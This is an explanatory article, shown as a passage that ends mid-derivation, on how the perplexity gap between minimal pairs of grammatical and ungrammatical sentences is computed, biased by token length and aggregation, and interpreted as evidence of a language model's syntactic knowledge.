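# The perplexity gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as a measure of what language models have learned about syntax

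## What is being compared when a model reads a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. The perplexity gap between a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one measures how much more probability, per token, the model assigns to the grammatical one. Researchers use this comparison to find out whether a model trained only to predict text has also learned rules of grammar, such as the rule that makes *the author laughs* grammatical and *the author laugh* ungrammatical. Because the comparison doesn't change the model, they can repeat it during training to see when the model learns a rule.

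### From next-token prediction to perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives a stretch of text, with no sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It then adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next, repeating this billions of times.

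The same predictions yield a probability for a whole sentence. Take *The author laughs*, with invented figures:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| author | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| laughs | 0.01 | −4.61 |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.000002, or two in a million. Longer sentences produce numbers with dozens of zeros, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum, −13.12, is the log-probability of the sentence. A log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable sentence.

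Perplexity puts the same information on a per-token scale. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens and dropping the minus sign gives 4.37, and raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 79. Loosely, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it faced 79 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means less surprising text, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

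### Grammatical, acceptable, probable

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky compared *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* with the same words in reverse, *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*. Both are nonsense, yet any speaker of English recognises only the first as grammatical. Chomsky concluded from such examples that the grammatical sentences of a language cannot be identified with those in a particular collection of recorded speech, those that have a meaning, or those that are statistically close to English. Language Log's *Furious sleeping continues* (2023) reproduces the passage.

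A sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language allow it. Linguists can't observe this directly, but they can observe acceptability, the reaction of native speakers. Warstadt, in *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*, calls such judgments the primary behavioural test of grammatical theories. Chomsky's reversed string is ungrammatical, and Sprouse and colleagues (2018) note that speakers report it as unacceptable, read it out in a flat, list-like intonation and struggle to remember it even after hearing it several times. But grammaticality and acceptability can differ. *The keys to the cabinet is on the table* is ungrammatical because its subject, *keys*, is plural, yet people produce sentences like it. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) point out in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* that such errors persist even when people are asked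 to judge sentences.

Probability is a third property, and Chomsky thought it useless here. He argued that presumably neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would have to reject both on the same grounds. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that this argument assumes a model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. When Chomsky wrote, statisticians already had methods for reserving some probability for unseen events. Pereira trained a very simple model of this kind on newspaper text. It predicted each word from the previous one through 16 hidden word classes, so two words could get a reasonable joint probability even if they had never appeared next to each other. The model gave the grammatical string about 200,000 times the probability of its reversal.

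This answers little more than Chomsky's particular challenge. The grammatical string was more probable than its reversal, but it was still very improbable, and a short, common error could easily be more probable. Classifying every string above some probability threshold as grammatical would not work either. Marvin and Linzen (2018) point out in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that there are infinitely many grammatical sentences. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so some must fall below any threshold. In practice, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) found in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that probability separates unmatched grammatical and ungrammatical strings poorly. A sentence's probability is informative about grammar only when compared with that of a closely matched sentence.

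### Why low perplexity on ordinary text is not enough

Developers commonly report a model's perplexity on a large body of text that they kept out of training. Low perplexity means that the model predicts the text well overall, but it may still handle the grammar poorly. Marvin and Linzen argue that perplexity reflects not only how well a model has learned syntax, but also how well it has learned which words tend to occur together and which meanings are likely. Most sentences are grammatically simple, and nearby words are usually enough to predict most of what comes next, so syntax contributes little to the average.

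Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural from only the common nouns before it, with every other word removed. The network was wrong only 4.2% of the time. A program with almost no access to sentence structure can therefore score well on ordinary text, because the cases it would get wrong are too rare to affect the average much.

Models with similar perplexity can differ a good deal in how well they handle syntax. Marvin and Linzen cite a comparison by Tran and colleagues in which one network had slightly better perplexity than another but made three times as many errors on difficult verb agreement. In a larger study, *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), Hu, Gauthier and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the same newswire text and gave them 34 sets of syntactic tests. One kind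 learned from sentences together with their grammatical trees. It scored clearly higher on the tests than a plain LSTM, a network that reads word by word and carries a running memory forward, even though its perplexity was worse at every size of training corpus (69.6 against 57.1 on the largest).

Perplexity and syntactic accuracy are only partly separable. Marvin and Linzen found that the three models in their experiment ranked in the same order on both measures, and called this result "unsatisfying" given what they had set out to show. Models that predict text better often handle syntax better too, but perplexity alone is not enough to identify the exceptions.

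### The minimal pair

Averaging over ordinary text can obscure the effect of syntax, which minimal pairs help isolate. A minimal pair consists of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ as little as possible. Warstadt gives the example of *Betsy is eager to sleep*, which is grammatical, and *Betsy is easy to sleep*, which is not. If *Betsy* is a rare name, it lowers the probability of both sentences. The model passes the test if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

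Linzen and colleagues applied the idea to subject–verb agreement in sentences from Wikipedia. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the subject is plural but the noun nearest the verb is singular, so a model that matches the verb to the last noun will choose *is*. Linguists call such a misleading noun an attractor. The researchers gave a language model each sentence up to the verb and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural verb forms. The model erred in 6.78% of all cases, but it did worse than chance on sentences with several attractors. A far larger model from Google erred 28.5% of the time on sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not a sufficient signal for learning such rules, but results from later models contradict this for agreement.

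Comparing the probability of a single word works only if the error is in that word and everything needed to detect it comes earlier. *No students have ever lived here* and *Most students have ever lived here* differ in their first word, but the error in the second sentence appears only at *ever*. Marvin and Linzen therefore compared the probabilities of whole sentences. Instead of searching existing text for examples, they generated about 350,000 pairs from templates, covering agreement, reflexive pronouns such as *himself*, and words such as *ever* that need a negative context. Their LSTM scored 94% on pairs like *The author laughs/laugh* but 50%, which is chance, on pairs like *The farmer that the parents love swims/swim*, where human participants scored 85%. They conceded that some of their contrasts were less clean than others because phrases such as *no students* and *most students*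 are not equally common.

Two resources covering a wider range of grammatical phenomena followed in 2020. One was *SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020), an online platform designed to let linguists write tests and run them on ready-made models. Its tests compare probabilities only at a chosen stretch of the sentence, usually across more than two versions of it. An agreement item might have four versions, with a singular and a plural subject each paired with the right and the wrong verb. To pass, the model must favour the right verb for both subjects. This is stricter than scoring each pair separately, because a model that always prefers singular verbs would get half of the pairs right but fail every four-way item.

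### The construction of BLiMP

The other resource, *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), uses only simple pairs and covers a wide range of grammar. It contains 67 test sets, called paradigms, of 1,000 English pairs each, grouped under 12 grammatical phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Paradigms | What the rule concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | matching *himself* or *themselves* to its noun |
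| Argument structure | 9 | which verbs take an object, and of what kind |
| Binding | 7 | which noun in the sentence *himself* may refer to |
| Control and raising | 5 | predicates that combine with *to* and a verb |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 8 | *that chair*, *those chairs* |
| Ellipsis | 2 | when a noun may go unsaid |
| Filler–gap | 7 | a question word and the empty place it belongs to |
| Irregular forms | 2 | *broke* against *broken* |
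| Island effects | 8 | phrases that a question word cannot leave |
| Negative polarity items | 7 | where *ever* and *any* may appear |
| Quantifiers | 4 | limits on phrases such as *at most six* |
| Subject–verb agreement | 6 | *the author laughs*, *the authors laugh* |

Linguists on the team wrote a template for each paradigm that set the order of the phrases in the good and the bad sentence. A script then filled the slots from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, each annotated for grammar and meaning to prevent wildly implausible combinations. For the polarity paradigm behind *The truck has clearly tipped over* and *The truck has ever tipped over*, the script draws a verb, generates any objects it requires, and puts the same phrase into both sentences, so that only the adverb differs.

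BLiMP can test one rule in several paradigms. For example, *Rachelle had bought that chair* becomes ungrammatical if the noun changes (*that chairs*) or if the determiner changes (*those chair*), and BLiMP tests these changes separately. In other paradigms, the two sentences contain the same words in a different order, as in *Which bikes is John fixing?* and *Which is John fixing bikes?* The sentences in a pair have the same length measured in vocabulary entries, but they can differ in number of words because an entry such as *drop by* counts the same as *visit*. The design doesn't guarantee an equal number of tokens either.

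To check that the contrasts were real, Warstadt and colleagues recruited American native speakers online. Twenty people picked the more acceptable sentence in five pairs from each paradigm, for 6,700 judgments in all. The majority agreed with the benchmark's label on 96.4% of pairs, and individuals agreed with it 88.6% of the time. A paradigm was kept only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, and two paradigms failed. This is good evidence that the templates capture contrasts English speakers perceive, but weaker evidence about any single pair, since the judges saw only 335 of the 67,000.

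*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that machine generation from templates often yields sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. The designers had acknowledged odd sentences such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*, but argued that the oddness affects both sentences in a pair equally.

When BLiMP appeared, GPT-2, then a leading model, chose the acceptable sentence in 81.5% of pairs, and a model that looked only at short runs of words did so in 61.2%. Models now do much better on the benchmark. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on transformers such as GPT-2 and found that the best models matched or exceeded human performance in 7 of the 11 categories they compared. The median model scores over 85% on every kind of agreement but below 75% on binding,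 quantifiers and islands, among others. BLiMP is still the field's standard benchmark, used by 29 of the 42 studies in the review that used one.

A model's final scores don't show how it learned. Warstadt and colleagues retrained an LSTM on samples of text ranging from 125,000 to 64 million tokens. Perplexity fell steadily from 595 to 53, but that curve didn't show how much the rate of learning varied between grammatical phenomena. With each doubling of the data, accuracy rose by about six percentage points on anaphor agreement and by less than half a point on islands.

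### Two readings of a pair

Suppose the model from the worked example gives *laugh* a probability of 0.001 after *The author*, a tenth of what it gave *laughs*. One way to compare the two sentences is to record only which has the lower perplexity, which here is the grammatical one. The share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity is the model's forced-choice accuracy, and random guessing would score 50%. Another way is to record the size of the difference. The logarithm of the perplexity is 4.37 for the grammatical sentence and 5.14 for the ungrammatical one, so the log-perplexity gap is 0.77. The gap would be negative if the ungrammatical sentence had the lower perplexity.

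Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains, and anyone who has them can test each one on the same sentence pairs. The pairs stay out of the training text, and the scores play no part in training. An early checkpoint that reflects only the fact that *laugh* is more common than *laughs* might have a gap of −0.30, a later one +0.05 and the last +0.77. Forced choice records these as wrong, right and right. The gap also shows that the middle checkpoint only barely preferred the grammatical sentence, and that most of the change in preference came after the model had begun to give the right answer.

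## How is the gap calculated, and what does sentence length do to it?

To calculate the gap, a researcher scores every token, adds up the scores for each sentence, divides by the number of tokens, subtracts one sentence's result from the other's and averages over many pairs. Published studies differ at nearly every step. Some of the differences are harmless, but others can reverse the result, so that the ungrammatical sentence scores better than the grammatical one.

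### From token scores to a gap

In symbols, the total log-probability of a sentence *s* with *n* tokens is

$$\log P(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

and its log perplexity is

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(s)=-\frac{1}{n}\log P(s)$$

Let *g* be the grammatical sentence of a pair and *u* the ungrammatical one. The total log-probability difference *D* and the log-perplexity gap *G* are then

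$$D=\log P(g)-\log P(u)$$

$$G=\log \mathrm{PPL}(u)-\log \mathrm{PPL}(g)=\frac{\log P(g)}{n_g}-\frac{\log P(u)}{n_u}$$

The order of subtraction changes because a better sentence has a higher probability but a lower perplexity. Both differences are positive when the model prefers the grammatical sentence. Not every paper follows this convention. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) define their main measure as grammatical minus ungrammatical, so a positive value means the model prefers the ungrammatical sentence. They subtract in the opposite order for one of their two methods of finding change points.

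If the two sentences have the same number of tokens, the gap is the total difference divided by that number. In the earlier example, *The author laughs/laugh*, the tenfold difference in probability at the verb gives a total difference of 2.30, and dividing by three tokens gives the gap of 0.77. When the token counts are equal, both measures rank the two sentences in the same order, so forced-choice accuracy is the same with either.

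The size of the gap still depends on sentence length. If the same tenfold difference occurred at one verb in a 12-token sentence, and the other tokens were equally probable in both versions, the gap would be only 0.19. This matters when comparing paradigms, because a smaller average gap may only mean that the sentences are longer. It isn't a problem when a researcher follows one set of pairs through training, since the sentences stay the same.

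### When the token counts differ

With unequal token counts, the two measures can disagree about the same pair. Suppose the grammatical sentence has five tokens and the ungrammatical one has six:

| | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 5 | −20 | −4.0 | 54.6 |
| Ungrammatical | 6 | −21 | −3.5 | 33.1 |

The total favours the grammatical sentence by 1, but the gap is −0.5, which favours the ungrammatical one. With the grammatical total fixed at −20, the two measures would disagree for any ungrammatical total between −20 and −24.

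Adding log-probabilities favours sentences with fewer tokens, because no log-probability is above zero. An extra token lowers the total, or leaves it unchanged if the model gave it a probability of 1. Averaging often favours longer sentences, because an extra token raises the average whenever it is easier to predict than the average token in the rest of the sentence. For example, the six-token sentence in the table could consist of five tokens that together score −20, like the grammatical sentence, plus a sixth that scores −1. Its perplexity would be much lower even though its first five tokens were no easier to predict.

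Matching the number of words doesn't prevent this bias, because sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. It may store *admire* as one token but need two for *admires*. *The author admires* is then one token longer than *The author admire*, so adding up the tokens' log probabilities penalises the grammatical sentence. With a plural subject, it penalises the ungrammatical sentence instead, so the bias can go in both directions within a single agreement paradigm.

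Ueda, Mita and colleagues (2024), in *Token-length Bias in Minimal-pair Paradigm Datasets*, give an example in which the total picks the wrong sentence. *That ice vaporized* is grammatical, whereas *That ice resembles* lacks an object. Both have three words and a full stop, but the tokeniser splits *vaporized* into *vapor* and *ized*:

| | That | ice | Verb | Full stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
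| *That ice vaporized.* | −6.0 | −10.1 | −9.8 and −5.3 | −4.9 | −36.0 |
| *That ice resembles.* | −6.0 | −10.1 | −10.6 | −7.9 | −34.5 |

(The totals differ slightly from the sums of the rounded entries.) The model gives the full stop a much lower probability after *resembles* because the object is missing, which favours the grammatical sentence by 3.0. But the two pieces of *vaporized* together add 4.5 more to the total than *resembles* does, so the total favours the ungrammatical sentence by 1.5. Dividing each total by its number of tokens reverses the result and gives a gap of about +1.4. The score should include punctuation because the full stop is the only token in this pair that reflects the missing object.

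### How large is the bias?

Ueda and colleagues tested this on BLiMP pairs, which they regenerated because the public version had been built from a word list with some errors. They kept only paradigms in which at least some pairs had unequal token counts. With GPT-2's tokeniser, that was true of 8,632 of the 31,000 pairs, or 28%. They then compared accuracy, based on total log-probability, between pairs with equal counts and pairs in which one sentence was longer. The table gives some of the results for the medium-sized GPT-2:

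| Paradigm | Equal token counts | Grammatical sentence longer | Grammatical sentence shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs that can drop their object | 59.0% | 15.2% | 82.3% |
| Verbs such as *vaporize*, which need no outside cause | 71.2% | 47.6% | 96.1% |
| Verbs that allow a passive (first set) | 93.3% | 61.3% | 99.3% |
| Agreement with regular plural subjects (second set) | 93.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% |
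| Determiner–noun agreement (first set) | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The bias is large for contrasts that are hard for the model and nearly absent for easy ones. Ueda and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when the grammatical sentence was more than two tokens longer than the ungrammatical one, though a few paradigms didn't show this pattern. RoBERTa, which uses context from both sides of a word, was much less sensitive to length. On verbs that can drop their object, its accuracy was 65.3% when the token counts were equal and 63.1% when the grammatical sentence was longer.

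Length probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Tokenisers mostly split rare words, so sorting pairs by token count also sorts them by word frequency. When the grammatical sentence is longer, it often contains the rarer verb, which would lower its total log probability even if the verb were a single token. The comparison shows that unequal pairs give misleading accuracies, but not how much of the error would remain if the tokeniser stored every word whole.

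Adding up token log-probabilities creates a further problem at the first checkpoints of a training study. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary, so each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens starts with a log-probability of about −10.8. If one sentence in a pair has five tokens and the other has six, the totals would initially differ by about 10.8 in favour of the shorter sentence. That difference would shrink as the model learned to predict text in general and the extra token became more probable, and a researcher plotting totals could mistake this for a change in grammatical preference. The perplexity gap starts near zero whatever the sentence lengths, which is a good reason to prefer it early in training.

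### Partial corrections

Dividing by the token count doesn't remove the bias, however. Ueda and colleagues found that the average log-probability per token in GPT-2 rose strongly with sentence length. The likely cause is that the model has little context at the start of a sentence. In *Masked Language Model Scoring*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) found that, in transcribed speech, GPT-2 gave the first token a much lower probability than later ones, and that probabilities rose as context accumulated. A longer sentence spreads the effect of the low initial probability over more tokens, which raises the average.

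Suppose both sentences in a pair begin with the same token, which scores −7.75. This score cancels out when one sentence's total is subtracted from the other's. In the per-token average, however, it contributes −1.55 to a five-token sentence and −1.29 to a six-token one, which moves the gap by 0.26 in favour of the longer sentence.

A compromise is to divide by a number that grows more slowly than length. Ueda and colleagues tested a score of this kind called PenLP:

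$$\mathrm{PenLP}(s)=\frac{\log P(s)}{\left(\frac{n+5}{6}\right)^{0.8}}$$

Going from 5 tokens to 10 doubles the divisor in an ordinary average but raises this one by only 38%. For the two pairs above, the three methods give these differences, with positive values favouring the grammatical sentence:

| Method | Invented pair (5 and 6 tokens) | *vaporized* and *resembles* (5 and 4 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
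| Total log-probability | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| PenLP | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| Log-perplexity gap | −0.5 | +1.4 |

PenLP scores fell as sentences grew longer, so PenLP corrected too little for length, whereas the ordinary average had corrected too much. Ueda and colleagues concluded that normalisation is ineffective for minimal pairs and can make results more confusing. Their BLiMP results are better for PenLP than that conclusion suggests, because accuracy stayed fairly steady across different token-count mismatches. PenLP clearly failed on COMPS, a dataset about the properties of things, such as whether a sock or a stocking absorbs sweat. Researchers also have to choose PenLP's exponent, here 0.8, and that value may not suit every model or checkpoint.

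Another option is to divide by the number of words. Salazar and colleagues recommend this when comparing the perplexities of models with different vocabularies, because per-token figures are only comparable if the models split text into tokens the same way. When both sentences in a minimal pair have the same number of words, though, the per-word gap is the total difference divided by that number. If both sentences in the invented pair had five words, their gap per word would be +0.2, with the same sign as the total and the same bias toward fewer tokens.

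Some corrections adjust for word frequency as well as length, including SLOR, which Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, use to score Romanian minimal pairs, and MORCELA, from Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*

The cleanest remedy is to use only pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens. Ueda and colleagues wrote a program that generates a pair, counts its tokens under every model being compared, and redraws the differing words in the ungrammatical sentence until the counts match, up to a limit of ten attempts. On the paradigm for verbs like *vaporize*, BERT trailed RoBERTa by 16.4 percentage points on the original pairs but by only 3.1 on the new ones. Some scores fell, including GPT-2's, which dropped from 82.9% to 67.1% on a paradigm about which subjects can perform an action. The new pairs also contain different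 words, so the changes can't all be attributed to equal length.

This method becomes awkward with many models, because the sentences in each pair must have equal token counts under every tokeniser, and each new group of models needs a new dataset. Researchers who follow one model through training have only one tokeniser to consider. They can discard pairs with unequal counts, which loses some of the rarer vocabulary, or report them separately.

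### Averaging over a thousand pairs

Once each pair has a gap, the usual summary is the mean over the *M* pairs in a paradigm:

$$\bar G=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\log \mathrm{PPL}(u_j)-\log \mathrm{PPL}(g_j)\right]$$

Taking logarithms before averaging makes each pair's contribution depend on the ratio between its two perplexities, so a rise from 50 to 100 counts as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000.

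Manna and colleagues reverse the order. They add up the perplexities of all grammatical sentences, do the same for the ungrammatical ones, and only then take logarithms. With the sign changed so that positive values favour the grammatical sentences, their formula is

$$G_{\text{sum}}=\log\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{PPL}(u_j)-\log\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{PPL}(g_j)$$

Three invented pairs are enough to make the two summaries disagree:

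| Pair | Grammatical perplexity | Ungrammatical perplexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | +0.69 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | +0.69 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,000 | −0.69 |
| Sum of perplexities | 2,110 | 1,220 | −0.55 |

The model assigns lower perplexity to the grammatical sentence in two of the three pairs, and the mean of the three gaps is +0.23. But the summed formula gives −0.55 (+0.55 with the sign used by Manna and colleagues), which indicates a preference for the ungrammatical sentences. The third pair supplies 95% of the grammatical total and 82% of the ungrammatical total, so the other two pairs have little effect on the result.

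Perplexities can plausibly be this uneven because exponentiation magnifies differences in the average log probability. When that average falls from −3.9 to −7.6 per token, perplexity rises from about 50 to 2,000. A short sentence with one or two rare words can easily have a perplexity in the thousands. For example, *That ice vaporized* has a perplexity of about 1,340, and *That ice resembles* about 5,570. Under the summed formula, a few pairs like this could outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

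This affects how to read the study's results, since Manna and colleagues use the sign of the summed measure to sort paradigms by whether the model's preference is right or wrong. A paradigm could be classed as a wrong preference even though the model gets most of its pairs right. They also calculate accuracy pair by pair, so readers can catch this error by checking both numbers. The reverse error is also possible, since a few pairs with very high ungrammatical perplexities can hide a widespread wrong preference.

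Salazar and colleagues pool the tokens instead. They add the log-probabilities of all acceptable sentences, divide by the total number of tokens in them, and do the same for the unacceptable sentences. Over the whole of BLiMP, the smaller version of BERT scored 59.2 on the acceptable sentences and 111.2 on the unacceptable ones, and the logarithm of the ratio is 0.63. Because they pool before exponentiating, extreme sentences can't dominate the result as they do in the summed formula, but longer sentences carry more weight because they contain more tokens.

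Warstadt and colleagues assumed that 1,000 pairs per paradigm would be enough to limit random noise. That is reasonable for accuracy or a mean of log gaps, but less safe for summed perplexities, which may depend on a small fraction of the pairs. To check this, one can draw many random samples from the pairs, with repeats allowed, and see how much the result varies. Popa and colleagues do this 10,000 times for their Romanian benchmark. They resample the training runs as well as the pairs, because models trained in the same way from different random starting points won't give identical scores.

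### The first token and the text before it

A left-to-right model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the first token has no context. Researchers usually solve this by putting a special marker in front of the sentence. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give GPT-2 the marker it uses for the boundary between documents, so that it can assign a probability to the first real token, and they leave the marker itself out of the score. Popa and colleagues also start from a beginning-of-text token.

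Without a start marker, a scoring program may have to leave out the first token. This doesn't change the gap between the two totals when both sentences begin with the same word. In the earlier pair *No/Most students have ever lived here*, however, it removes the difference in frequency between *No* and *Most* and keeps only the first word's effect on later words. That may even be a better test of the grammatical rule, but it is a different measurement, and it reduces both token counts by one. If a study switched methods halfway through a series of checkpoints, its results would show a jump unrelated to learning.

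Earlier sentences can also change the result. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues tested this in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) by putting up to 1,000 tokens of other text before minimal pairs and scoring only the sentences in the pairs. They tested GPT-2 and five sizes of Meta's OPT model on BLiMP and SyntaxGym. The added text was either from Wikipedia or made up of other test sentences, which could be grammatical or ungrammatical and came from the same test set as the pair or a different one.

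Adding Wikipedia text as context had almost no effect on accuracy. Adding grammatical sentences from the same BLiMP paradigm raised it by up to 20 percentage points. When the added text was ungrammatical sentences from the same paradigm and passed 700 tokens, the largest OPT model's accuracy fell by more than 70 points, to far below chance. Ungrammatical sentences from other paradigms lowered accuracy by at most about 20 points. Overlap in words or in simple sentence structure didn't explain the pattern. Sinha and colleagues concluded that the models were picking up the particular kind of violation from the context and continuing it.

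The largest model in that experiment had 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The practical lesson is to score each pair separately. If a program fed BLiMP's sentences to the model as one continuous document, half of the sentences in its context would contain the type of error being tested. These errors would bias the scores, and the bias would probably change from checkpoint to checkpoint because models learn to use context during training.

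Sinha and colleagues also report that the difference in perplexity between the two sentences shrank sharply as the context grew. Anyone measuring the gap with a context needs to leave the added tokens out of the token count they divide by. If that count included 1,000 shared tokens, a tenfold difference in probability at one word would produce a gap of only about 0.002.

Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2025) argue that raw sentence probabilities may understate the grammatical knowledge of recent models, because developers train these models to respond to prompts. They therefore use prompts and templates to obtain judgements. This approach suits a finished assistant better than an early checkpoint, which might fail the test only because it can't yet follow instructions.

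### Models that read in both directions

BERT and RoBERTa are masked language models, which are trained to predict hidden tokens in a sentence from the words on both sides. They don't predict a sentence's tokens from left to right, so the formula for total log-probability doesn't apply to them.

Salazar and colleagues evaluated a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. The program makes one copy of the sentence for each token, hides a different token in each copy, and asks the model for the probability of the hidden token. It then adds the logarithms:

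$$\mathrm{PLL}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid \text{all other tokens in } s)$$

A sentence's pseudo-perplexity is the exponential of its negative average log probability per token, with each token masked in turn, and the gap can be the difference between two sentences' log pseudo-perplexities. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how masked models acquire syntax, illustrates the scoring with *These patients do respect themselves* and *These patients do respect himself*. If their average log probabilities per token were −0.8 and −6.0, the model would correctly favor the grammatical sentence, and the gap would be 5.2. The method is slow because a ten-token sentence needs ten predictions, which must be repeated at every checkpoint in a study of training.

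Adding up a masked model's log-probabilities for each word does not give the log-probability of the sentence, because the model predicts each word from the words on both sides of it. Salazar and colleagues show this with *San Francisco*. GPT-2, which uses only the preceding words, assigns a log-probability of −7.749 to *San* and −0.944 to *Francisco*, for a total of −8.693. RoBERTa predicts *San* using *Francisco* as context and assigns it −0.006. It assigns −1.000 to *Francisco*, for a total of −1.006. The totals differ by more than seven, even though both models assign *Francisco* a similar probability after *San*.

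A gap of 0.5 in BERT doesn't mean the same as a gap of 0.5 in GPT-2, because one agreement error can lower BERT's score twice. GPT-2 scores words from left to right, so *himself* gets a low probability after *patients*, but the score for *patients* doesn't change because it was computed before *himself* appeared. BERT is a masked model and scores each word using the words on both sides, so the mismatch can lower the probability of both *himself* and *patients*.

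Using the words on both sides of a position can also help a model choose correctly. In *The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have resembled those photographs*, GPT-2 scored the sentence higher with *has*, probably because of the nearby singular name, while BERT scored it higher with *have*. The smaller version of BERT scored 84.2% on BLiMP, compared with 82.6% for a GPT-2 with three times as many parameters. Salazar and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's larger advantage on islands and negative polarity items to its use of words on both sides. Some of the apparent difference in grammatical knowledge between models may therefore come from how much of the sentence each can use.

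Hiding one token at a time can inflate the scores of words that the tokeniser has split. Kauf and Ivanova give the example of *souvenir*, which BERT reads as *so*, *uven* and *ir*. Each piece is easy to predict when the other two are visible, so a rare word can get a very high score. In a set of simple sentences where almost a fifth of the words were split, sentences with more tokens generally came out as more probable, although summing the token scores should have the opposite effect. Averaging makes the problem worse because each easily predicted piece also raises the average.

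Their correction hides the current piece of a word together with all later pieces of the same word. The model predicts *so* without seeing *uven* or *ir*, then *uven* from *so*, and finally *ir* from the first two. They also tried hiding the whole word every time, but this penalised split words too heavily. On BLiMP, the left-to-right correction gave the best accuracy for all four models they tested:

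| Model | One token hidden | Current and later pieces hidden | Whole word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 84.2% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| BERT (large) | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| RoBERTa (base) | 85.4% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 86.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |

Kauf and Ivanova also found that the corrected scores agreed much more closely with GPT-2's scores for the same sentences and had the expected relation to sentence length and word frequency. These findings matter because higher accuracy alone wouldn't prove that a scoring method is better. The correction makes masked models behave more like left-to-right ones, including in their bias towards sentences with fewer tokens. When Ueda and colleagues used it for BERT, the model's accuracy on verbs that can drop their object still fell from 64.0% with equal token counts to 22.3% when the grammatical sentence was longer.

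## Why would a difference in probability reveal knowledge of grammar?

A correctly calculated gap shows only that the model assigns one sentence a higher probability than the other, so concluding that the model has learned a grammatical rule requires further justification. Researchers long relied on the informal argument that if two sentences differ only in grammar, only grammar can explain the difference in their probabilities. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu and colleagues formalized this argument and tested it on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

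### A message and an error

Their account begins with how people produce text. Someone has a message in mind and puts it into words, usually following the rules of the language and occasionally making a mistake. A sentence can be improbable because few people want to say such a thing, or because saying it that way takes an error. In symbols, the probability of a string *s* is

$$P(s)=\sum_{m}\sum_{e}P(s\mid m,e)\,P(e\mid m)\,P(m)$$

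where *m* is a message and *e* records whether the writer made an error. Reading from right to left, the terms are the chance that someone wants to express the message, the chance that they do or don't slip in expressing it, and the chance that this particular string results. The sum covers all messages because the same string could come from more than one.

For a matched pair, most of this drops out. Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical form. (They treat a choice of wording, such as *gave the children presents* over *gave presents to the children*, as part of the message.) If errors are rare, nearly all the probability of the grammatical sentence *g* comes from people who meant *m* and expressed it correctly. Writing ε for the probability of an error,

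$$P(g)\approx(1-\varepsilon)\,P(m)\approx P(m)$$

The ungrammatical sentence *u* takes the same message and a slip. If a writer could make any of *K* different errors, the chance of making this one is ε/*K*, so

$$P(u)\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,P(m)$$

Taking logarithms and subtracting gives the total log-probability difference:

$$D=\log P(g)-\log P(u)\approx\log P(m)-\log P(m)-\log\frac{\varepsilon}{K}=\log\frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

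Both sentences convey the same message, so the message's probability cancels out of the difference between their log probabilities, and only the probability of the error matters. Suppose writers make a grammatical error once in 100 sentences, and there are 20 equally likely errors. The ungrammatical sentence is then about 2,000 times less probable than the grammatical one, and the difference in natural log probability is 7.6, whether the message is an everyday remark or something nobody has ever said. If both sentences have ten tokens, the log-perplexity gap is 0.76.

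The full derivation has one more term, because *u* might also be a botched version of some other message:

$$D\approx\log\frac{K}{\varepsilon}-\log\frac{P(M_1)}{P(m)}$$

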